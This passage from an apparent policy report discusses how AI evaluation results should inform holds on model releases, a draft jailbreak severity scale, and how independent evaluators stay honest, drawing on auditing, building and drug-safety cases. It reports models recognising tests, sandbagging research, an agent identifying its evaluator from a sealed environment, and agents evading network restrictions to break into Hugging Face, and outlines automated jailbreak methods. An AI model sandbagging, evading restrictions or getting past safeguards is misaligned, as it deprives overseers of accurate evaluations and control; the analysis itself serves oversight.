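Unbounded harm is harder to deal with because no test can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance. A $1,000 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion at the first probability, which would justify the $300 million hold, but only $1 million at the second, so the decision would depend on a made-up number. The same reasoning could also justify release, because a delayed model might have prevented some other catastrophe. For harms like these, it seems better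 to ask for a detailed account of how the model would cause the harm, and to test the steps that can be tested, than to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

### Why a test can understate what a model can do

The invented test had a known accuracy, but real evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a capability, partly because they stop testing too early. In spring 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Criminals with enough money can buy more tokens than the test allowed.

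Mythos Preview also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it attacks such equipment. A reader who saw only the word "failed" would probably have concluded that the model was bad at it.

OpenAI tried to reduce this kind of error in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. This is much better evidence than a low score from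 an unmodified model, though other people with more time or better data might have got further.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the best model could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a supposedly sealed test environment, had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating the agent, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

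Recognising a test matters most if a model then hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the institute published the results of a game in which one team trained models, some to underperform on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably identify those models using ten detection methods. Extra training on correct answers was a more promising way to bring out the hidden ability. Sandbagging would also lead different tests to miss the same ability, because a model that hides it from one evaluator can hide it from the next, so five clean results would be little stronger evidence than one.

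Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability. Cheating can inflate its score, and a simulated network with no defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be in practice.

### Dangerous compared with what

Even an accurate finding can be weak evidence of risk if nobody can compare it with what attackers can do without the model. The companies have found this comparison hard to make. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question. A developer could compare its model with a search engine, the best model already on sale or a skilled person working alone, and would get a different answer each time.

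Any baseline also changes over time. According to AISI, recent Chinese models with published weights were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A capability that only one company's model has today may therefore be free to download by next summer. That limits how much harm a long hold can prevent, but the delay may still help if defenders use it to repair their systems.

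Evaluators can supply a baseline by running the same test on several models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Restricting one well-defended model therefore does little about any task that a badly defended model can also do. The leaderboard compares safeguards, though, so an official would still have to find out whether Grok or Gemini was capable enough to be a substitute.

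### What a clean result is worth

In the invented example, one clean result cuts the probability of the capability from 2% to about 0.2% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models. If weak elicitation means it catches only half, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%, which is not very reassuring when a mistake could cost billions.

Jailbreak testing in 2026 shows how quickly a clean record can go out of date. CNAS recounts that in January testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. That many failures would put the success rate below about one in 60,000 if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, but attackers learn and invent new methods. In February UK AISI published its automated attack, which builds a jailbreak gradually by tracking which distorted versions of a request get past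 the filters. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. They later broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer agent tasks within days.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect proof of safety. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Most decisions depend on how hard the next jailbreak will be to find, which the proof doesn't show. A safeguard that takes a skilled team three months to break stops far more criminals than one anybody can break in an afternoon.

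A report that finds no problem should state how much time and computing power the testers used, which version they tested and what they didn't try. A decision-maker can use a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 200 hours by four specialists", but not the word "safe" on its own.

### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Soon after the model returned, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

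Four criteria determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. It earns the maximum of 4 points if the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.
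- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

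The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already produced a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak could be combined with other known flaws. For the most severe class, Anthropic has promised to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

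Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output gives attackers no new capability and the level falls to CJS-0. The same adjustment, applied to weaker models, reversed the decision in the invented example.

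For Harrow's hospital jailbreak, ease would score high because the attack worked in seven of ten attempts. Discoverability would score low as long as only the evaluator and the company knew about the attack. Breadth is unknown because the tester tried only one simulated network. Capability gain, the score that could end the assessment, is also unknown until somebody gives other models the same task.

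By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would have scored CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. But the technique might have unlocked more than the researchers tried, so the scale should require testers to try a jailbreak on harder tasks before scoring it CJS-0.

Adding the scores is also an odd choice, since the factors that determine expected harm multiply. A jailbreak that is public and that anyone can use gets points for both, even if it unlocks very little.

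### What critics object to

The most common complaint is that developers grade findings about their own products. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, support a shared scale but point out that outsiders often can't see the criteria. Their 2026 paper, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argues that a developer has a reason to understate a finding's severity, because it likes to advertise that its safeguards survived outside testing. They want published criteria, an appeal to an independent expert, and public statistics on how often a company overrules the expert. They also propose that an independent clearing house later grade every report and pass it to all the affected companies, much as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988.

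They also want scales for other dangers, since Anthropic's scale covers only hacking. A scale is useful only if someone reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, objects that the scale leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The newsletter cites the history of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws and the inspiration for Anthropic's scale. For years American agencies set repair deadlines by that score, although it doesn't show whether anybody is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more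 of the circumstances. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of a competing scoring project, so he isn't neutral about where the work should be done, but the lesson he draws from CVSS is good.

Three of CNAS's four criteria closely match parts of Anthropic's draft: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it has spread. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth seems worth including because an attack on a real network takes many steps. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, so the developer would no longer decide the capability score.

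The work has since moved to the industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. A forum of competitors is less likely than a single company to write rules that suit one product, though its members still share an interest in low grades.

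### Matching the evidence to the response

A decision-maker has to know how severe a jailbreak is, how certain the finding is, and whether the model is already in use. The table applies the decision rule to common situations, assuming the harm is serious. Some of the answers would change if the response were very easy or very burdensome.

| What the evidence shows | Suitable response | What should happen next |
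|---|---|---|
| One automated test is positive and nobody has checked the records | Advisory report, with a duty to respond | Check for cheating and marking errors; run the test on weaker models |
| One checked positive result, with a launch close | Short deployment hold with a fixed end date | A different team retests by another method; the hold lapses if the result is clean |
| Two independent positive results for a capability that weaker models lack | Deployment hold, or release only to vetted users | Release once the safeguards pass an outside test |
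| A repeatable jailbreak that unlocks only what other models already provide | Routine patch, with no hold | Publish after the fix |
| A repeatable jailbreak that unlocks a serious new capability in a model already in use | Mandatory fix; block the affected function meanwhile | Retest with variations of the attack; withdraw the model if the block fails |
| A broad, easy jailbreak that is public, or real attacks under way | Immediate withdrawal, or access only for users whose identity the developer has checked | Review within days, then narrow the restriction if possible |
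| One checked positive result for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish | Hold on publishing the weights | Test again after training the model to be as dangerous as possible |
| A clean result | No restriction | Record the effort spent; retest after major updates or new attack methods |

A hold on publishing a model's weights requires less certainty about the finding than a hold on an ordinary launch, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are public. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, an official can sometimes let the launch go ahead while waiting for a second result, since the company can quickly withdraw the model if that result confirms the danger.

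Publicly naming the company can accompany most of these responses, but at least a second person needs to check the finding first, because a retraction rarely gets as much attention as the accusation.

### Thresholds or judgement

A government could write such a table into law, so that each result automatically triggers a specific response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. It models these levels on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for pathogen laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have to publish them within six months.

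Fixed thresholds make it harder for officials to favour one company or put off an unpleasant decision. They also let developers know in advance what will stop a launch, so developers can build safeguards before they need them. Anthropic got no such warning before the order against Fable 5, and OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 although the model was below the "critical" cyber threshold in the company's own framework.

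It is hard to set a numerical threshold that stays meaningful. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an advanced hacking capability today may be a routine defensive tool later. For example, a threshold set at the ability to find the Log4Shell flaw would have made sense in December 2021 but would now catch harmless products. Developers can also train for a known test, and prompt corrective action in banking showed that a fixed measure can miss trouble until late.

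Nuclear facilities are easier to sort into levels than AI models, because inspectors can measure how much dangerous material is in a building. Evaluators have no comparable measurement for a model, because its test score depends on how hard the testers tried.

Case-by-case judgement can account for all this, but it is slow and gives officials a lot of discretion. It also tends to favour whichever side has more staff to argue its case.

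Anthropic's own practice suggests a way to fix the response in advance while leaving room for judgement about the evidence. The company had already written that models able to give substantial help with biological or chemical weapons would need stricter protections, known as ASL-3. Its plan for them listed real-time filters, later monitoring of use, access controls, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and a rapid response to new ones. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. A company can still change its own rule at any time.

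For a regulator, automatic triggers make most sense for steps that impose little burden and can be reversed. One checked positive result could automatically trigger notice to the developer, a comparison with weaker models, and a hold of perhaps two weeks for a retest. In the invented example, this would briefly stop 67 of every 1,000 models, most of them harmless. Longer holds and withdrawals should require somebody to weigh the particular case and give written reasons. The trigger should be set relative to what other widely available models can do, and a technical body should update that comparison every few months. If the short hold ends and nobody has made the case for a longer one, the developer should be free to launch.

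## Whether evaluators without power stay independent

Every response to a finding depends on the evaluator reporting it accurately. An evaluator has reasons not to if it could lose a contract or early access to the next model over an unfavorable report, or if its director could be fired for one.

### What an evaluator has to control

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who gives it access to the model, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, and who decides what it tests and publishes. It can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

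| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access to unreleased models | Who appoints and dismisses | Who decides what it tests and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Developers | The British government | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
| CAISSI | American taxpayers | Developers | The US administration | The centre, though officials have paused its public reports |
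| EU AI Office | The EU budget | Developers, under a legal duty | The European Commission | The European Commission |
| METR | Donors | Developers | Its own board | METR, within its agreements with developers |
| An auditor that a developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract provides |

An evaluator's funding is not always easy to classify. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free credits to run their models. Adan and colleagues count a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls, but they consider a provider's credits only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

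A study of 12 African evaluation projects found that teams which designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, data, money or model access those tests needed, never had more than partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, since the study counts the ability to repeat a test and continue the work as part of independence. The definition is sensible, though, because an evaluator that can publish anything about this year's model is not very independent if the developer can refuse it access to next year's.

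### Two opposite worries

Some people worry that an evaluator without legal power needs the developer's goodwill and will soften its findings to keep it. They usually want to give evaluators more power.

The other worry is that giving evaluators power exposes them to pressure. Once a test result can stop a product worth billions of dollars, the developer's lobbyists and the government's political staff both have a strong interest in the result. On this view, testers should stay separate from enforcers. The examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of legal power and still described pressure to reduce the burden on banks.

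### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors there got work and pay, then measured whether they became more honest.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average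 (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

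Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. A report just below the limit kept the plant out of trouble, and the auditor could write it without measuring anything. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the limit.

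The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad firms with better ones.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of plants within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference came from a few extreme readings under the old system, and when the researchers capped them, the estimated fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

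The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system just when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. The researchers also think some of the changes would do little alone. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks could keep the money and invent the readings. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted only some of the tested changes, including random assignment and rechecks, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. The permanent system may therefore not work as well as the experiment did.

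The experiment changed how auditors were chosen and paid. They could not fine or close a plant under either system, yet they became much more honest under the new one, which is a good reason to doubt that an evaluator without power must soften its findings. But the regulator that read their reports could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off water or electricity to about a tenth. Honest reports about an AI developer that faces no such regulator might change its conduct much less.

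### Building inspectors chosen by developers

From the mid-1980s, a developer in England could hire a private firm, called an approved inspector, to check a building in place of the local council. Council inspectors also depended on developers' fees, so they had to compete for the work. In her 2018 review after the Grenfell fire, Judith Hackitt objected to this arrangement because it let developers pick their own regulator.

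The public inquiry into the fire reached a similar conclusion in its final report of September 2024. It found that private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had created the same kind of conflict for councils. It especially criticized the National House Building Council (NHBC), one of the largest private inspectors. The NHBC knew builders were widely using combustible insulation on tall buildings, contrary to official guidance, but was unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how common the practice was.

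Grenfell Tower itself had a council inspector, though. The council could take enforcement action against builders, which private inspectors could not, but its inspector never properly checked whether the cladding met the regulations. He told the inquiry that he had been responsible for more than 100 projects at once. The council could not use its legal power to protect residents if its staff had no time to find the fault.

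The inquiry relied on documents and witnesses, and nobody has studied English building inspection the way the economists studied auditing in Gujarat, so it isn't known whether private inspectors missed dangerous faults more often than council inspectors did. The inquiry asked for an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work, and the government set one up in 2025. Developers of tall residential buildings had already lost the right to choose their inspector in October 2023, when the Building Safety Regulator took over inspection. That removed the conflict of interest, but it also sent every tall residential building through the regulator's long queue.

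### The safety reviewers in the Vioxx case

When Merck's painkiller Vioxx was on sale, the FDA had one office that approved new drugs and another that studied the harm they did afterwards. The safety office could only advise, so to get a drug's warning strengthened or the drug taken off the market, it had to persuade the office that had approved the drug.

David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, led a study of records from about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. The risk of serious heart disease was more than three times as high for people who took high doses of Vioxx as for users of a competing drug. In August 2004, as he prepared to present the results, he proposed to conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

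Merck withdrew Vioxx at the end of September 2004 without an FDA order, after its own trial found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. That November, Graham told a Senate committee that managers had pressed him to change his conclusion. He said a senior official in the office that approves drugs had argued that he should change it because the FDA wasn't considering a warning against the high dose. FDA leaders replied that his draft had gone through ordinary scientific review, in which colleagues are supposed to object.

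The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review how the agency monitored drugs. In 2006 the institute's committee found that the FDA's safety office had too little formal authority. It recommended that the safety office and the office that reviews new drugs share responsibility for safety decisions after approval, and that a safety scientist join the team reviewing each new drug. It also recommended a fixed six-year term for the head of the FDA. It did not recommend the separate safety centre that Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd had proposed. In 2009 the two offices signed an agreement that gave them an equal say on important safety questions.

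The case supports both worries. The safety office had good evidence but too little power to act on it. The approving office had that power, but this gave it a reason to resist the evidence, because a warning or withdrawal would have suggested that its original decision was wrong. If an AI evaluator also had to approve releases, it would have a similar reason to play down a danger it discovered later.

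Funding rules had made the imbalance worse. Industry fees sped up drug reviews in the 1990s, but until 2002 the FDA could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale.

Graham spoke out despite his lack of power. He testified, a leading medical journal published his study in 2005, and he kept his job. No drug company was his client, and civil-service rules made him hard to fire. Those protections seem to have done more to keep him independent than authority over Merck would have.

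### The American centre and the White House

Turnover at CAISI suggests that an evaluator can face political pressure even without the power to block a model. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. The three senior staff the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official said the reasons were poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a need for the centre's leaders to be closer to decisions on AI.

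That is a reasonable aim, because a test result is useless if it reaches the decision-maker too late. But in June the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Officials have a reason to want a finding that justifies a restriction they have already imposed, or to want no finding if they have promised the industry light regulation.

Critics told the AP they fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's results to please the industry. Others said that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the centre has stopped publishing most of its work, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did.

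American inspectors general also have little formal power. They investigate federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An evaluator can therefore attract political pressure even without formal power, if its findings embarrass or help someone powerful. Separating testers from enforcers removes one source of pressure, but testers also need protection from dismissal.

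### Seventeen days without early access

Cairncross's office also interfered with the British institute. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report of 24 September that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the office made the request because "they’re American companies" and because the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners.

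Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access.

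People who worry about goodwill usually mean the developer's, but the institute lost access because a foreign government asked Anthropic to end it. The White House request explains the loss better than any annoyance at Anthropic over the institute's report on Mythos 5's attacks, published only the month before. Anthropic kept working with the institute to explain those attacks.

The episode was also a small test of whether the institute would soften its findings under pressure. On 28 September, four days after the news broke, it published its finding on unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This was awkward because OpenAI was one of the two companies whose cooperation the institute needed. Two months later, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports, the institute said current safety methods had "significant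 limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. This general warning is weaker evidence of independence because it is not about a specific company.

There is little public evidence so far that UK AISI softens its findings, but outsiders can't see what it left out or how its agreements with developers affect the wording of its reports. Public funding probably helps a good deal in keeping it independent. A private tester with one large client and no public budget would have found it much harder to publish the result on GPT-6 Astra.

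### Evaluators who work inside the company

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can see problems that never show up in a few weeks of testing before a launch.

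For example, OpenAI's agents were getting around network restrictions during training and internal tests from May of that year. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into Hugging Face. An evaluator who received only the finished model would have had no chance to notice. One already working inside OpenAI might also have missed the problem, but could at least have asked about the traffic in May.

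Evaluators may start to see things as their hosts do. Bank supervisors know this problem well because they work inside the largest banks year-round. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Many described colleagues who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one had seen this happen within three weeks. These examiners did not depend on the banks for their pay, and their agency had strong legal powers.

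Paying embedded evaluators makes the problem worse. The US aviation regulator lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a House committee reported that 39% of those who replied to a 2016 company survey had felt undue pressure in this work. These employees had legal authority to withhold approval, but Boeing set their pay and controlled their careers. If Harrow employs the person who tests its model, giving that person the power to stop the launch will not solve the problem.

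Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether an outside checker, even one who works in the company's building, is paid by the company or answers to it. The promises Amodei and Altman made are voluntary, so their value depends on details like these. The companies would have to let someone else choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would also need to be free to report a danger to the government or another outside body without asking the company first. If a company later expels an evaluator, it should have to make that public, because otherwise it could quietly replace a strict evaluator with a friendlier one.

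Rotation can help keep evaluators and company staff from becoming too close, as can a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the company. American law requires senior bank examiners who leave the government to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for AI auditors in both directions, so a developer's former employees would also have to wait before auditing it. These waits may be hard on a field with few experts, many of whom have already worked at one of the companies.

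### Auditors by the end of December

The six companies that have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 will choose and pay those auditors themselves. Plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment, but they at least had to pick from auditors the regulator had certified. The AP reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the voluntary safety promises companies had made in September.

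A hiring deadline may also favour less independent auditors. A company with a few weeks left will look for an available firm that quickly accepts its terms, and an auditor that insists on being free to publish its findings will take longer to negotiate with. This is a reason to judge auditors by their contracts, once those are known, rather than by how many companies met the deadline.

Credit ratings suggest how such contracts could affect the results. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. A frontier model developer could easily become an audit firm's largest client.

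Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the developer, and standard contract terms would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Companies still chose and paid their auditors after that reform, but the board inspected the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

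They also describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, and put the best current work in AI at the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. A clean report from one of the auditors hired this month will therefore depend a lot on the developer's honesty, even if the auditor is completely independent.

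### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it protects the evaluator from | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding, with somebody else assigning evaluators | Losing income because of an unwelcome finding | Access to models; conditions attached to the pooled money |
| Access by law | A developer's refusal to share a model | Enforcement against foreign developers; political pressure |
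| Fixed terms for leaders | Dismissal because of an unwelcome finding | Budget cuts; governments that ignore the rule |
| Skilled-person reviews | The developer's control over the questions and the choice of reviewer | The reviewer's hope of other work; secrecy |

Pooled funding has the best evidence behind it. Large developers would pay a levy in proportion to revenue, and a public body would use the money to send evaluators to each developer. The random rechecks used in Gujarat would also be worth copying, with a second team repeating perhaps a fifth of the tests.

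Random assignment is harder to copy. The Gujarat study had 34 to 42 audit firms each year, all taking the same standard measurements. AI has far fewer capable evaluators, and they specialise in different dangers, so a random draw might assign a team that studies deception to test whether a model can help make biological weapons. The public body would probably have to choose the evaluator itself or draw at random within each specialism. It would also need freedom to decide how to spend the levy. The FDA's fees were pooled, but they still favoured quick approvals over safety monitoring for a decade.

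**A legal right of access** to models would make it harder for a developer to punish an evaluator by withholding the next model. UK AISI has no such right, and the British government doesn't want to create one. In early December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)).

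His concern has some basis. A developer could launch in Britain last, or not at all. A British statute would also have had little force in September, because the companies would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the government of the country where they are based. The EU's market is much larger, so the AI Act's right of access is harder to ignore. But Reynolds's argument means that Britain's main protection against a dangerous new model depends on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

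Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for British testing firms and do more research on topics such as tracing what AI agents have done. Other countries' institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Such work would be useful, and a developer's refusal to give access would then harm the institute less, but the work would not show whether an unreleased model could break into a hospital's computers.

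**Fixed terms** would make it harder to dismiss the head of a testing body over a result. One might have protected the director of the US centre, who was dismissed in April, though it isn't publicly known whether the dismissal had anything to do with testing. The term should be longer than a minister or president usually stays in office, as the Institute of Medicine's proposed six years would have been. But the inspectors general lost their jobs despite having legal protection, and a government could still cut the testing body's budget if it couldn't dismiss the director.

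**Skilled-person reviews** come from British financial regulation. Under section 166 of a 2000 act, a regulator worried about a bank can require a report from an outside expert, usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator writes the questions. It either approves the expert the bank proposes or appoints one itself, and the bank pays in both cases. The report goes to the regulator, so the bank can't withhold it.

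Two cases involving the consultancy Promontory suggest that it matters who orders the work. The bank Standard Chartered had hired Promontory to review its dealings with Iran and other countries under American sanctions. In 2015 New York's financial regulator found that Promontory had softened the language of its reports to favour the bank. Promontory paid $15 million and agreed to stay out of some new work in the state for six months. In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ordered a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland treated small businesses in trouble. Promontory carried out that review and found that the bank had treated many of these customers badly. Two cases from different countries prove little, but they fit what happened in Gujarat, where the same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen them.

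The Royal Bank of Scotland case also shows the main weakness of these reviews, which is that control over the findings passes from the bank to the regulator. Promontory finished its report in 2016, but the regulator published only a summary the following year. The full text came out in February 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it. Reviewers may also go easy on a bank that could hire them again, so the regulator should bar them from other work for that bank for a time.

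This kind of review would work well for Harrow. A regulator would choose an evaluator, ask it whether the jailbreak works on other networks and whether weaker models could do the same, and send Harrow the bill. The evaluator would have no power over the launch and no reason to please the company. But this requires a regulator with the authority to order the review and act on the answer, and Britain and the United States have no such regulator for frontier models. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model.

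None of these remedies requires giving the evaluator power to block a release. An evaluator can have a legal right to see the model, as the NTSB has a right to collect evidence after a crash, while someone else decides what happens to the product. The evaluator should also have the right to publish its findings after a fixed delay, with details that would help attackers removed. Otherwise a regulator or minister who dislikes a result could suppress it, even though the developer no longer can.

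## Who should hold the power to block a model, and under what checks

If evaluators don't need the power to block a model, someone else has to hold it. Congress has not passed a law for this, so the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed clearer powers. Their proposals differ most in how much an official must prove before blocking a model, and in whether the model stays on sale while the decision is disputed.

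### Three bills in Congress

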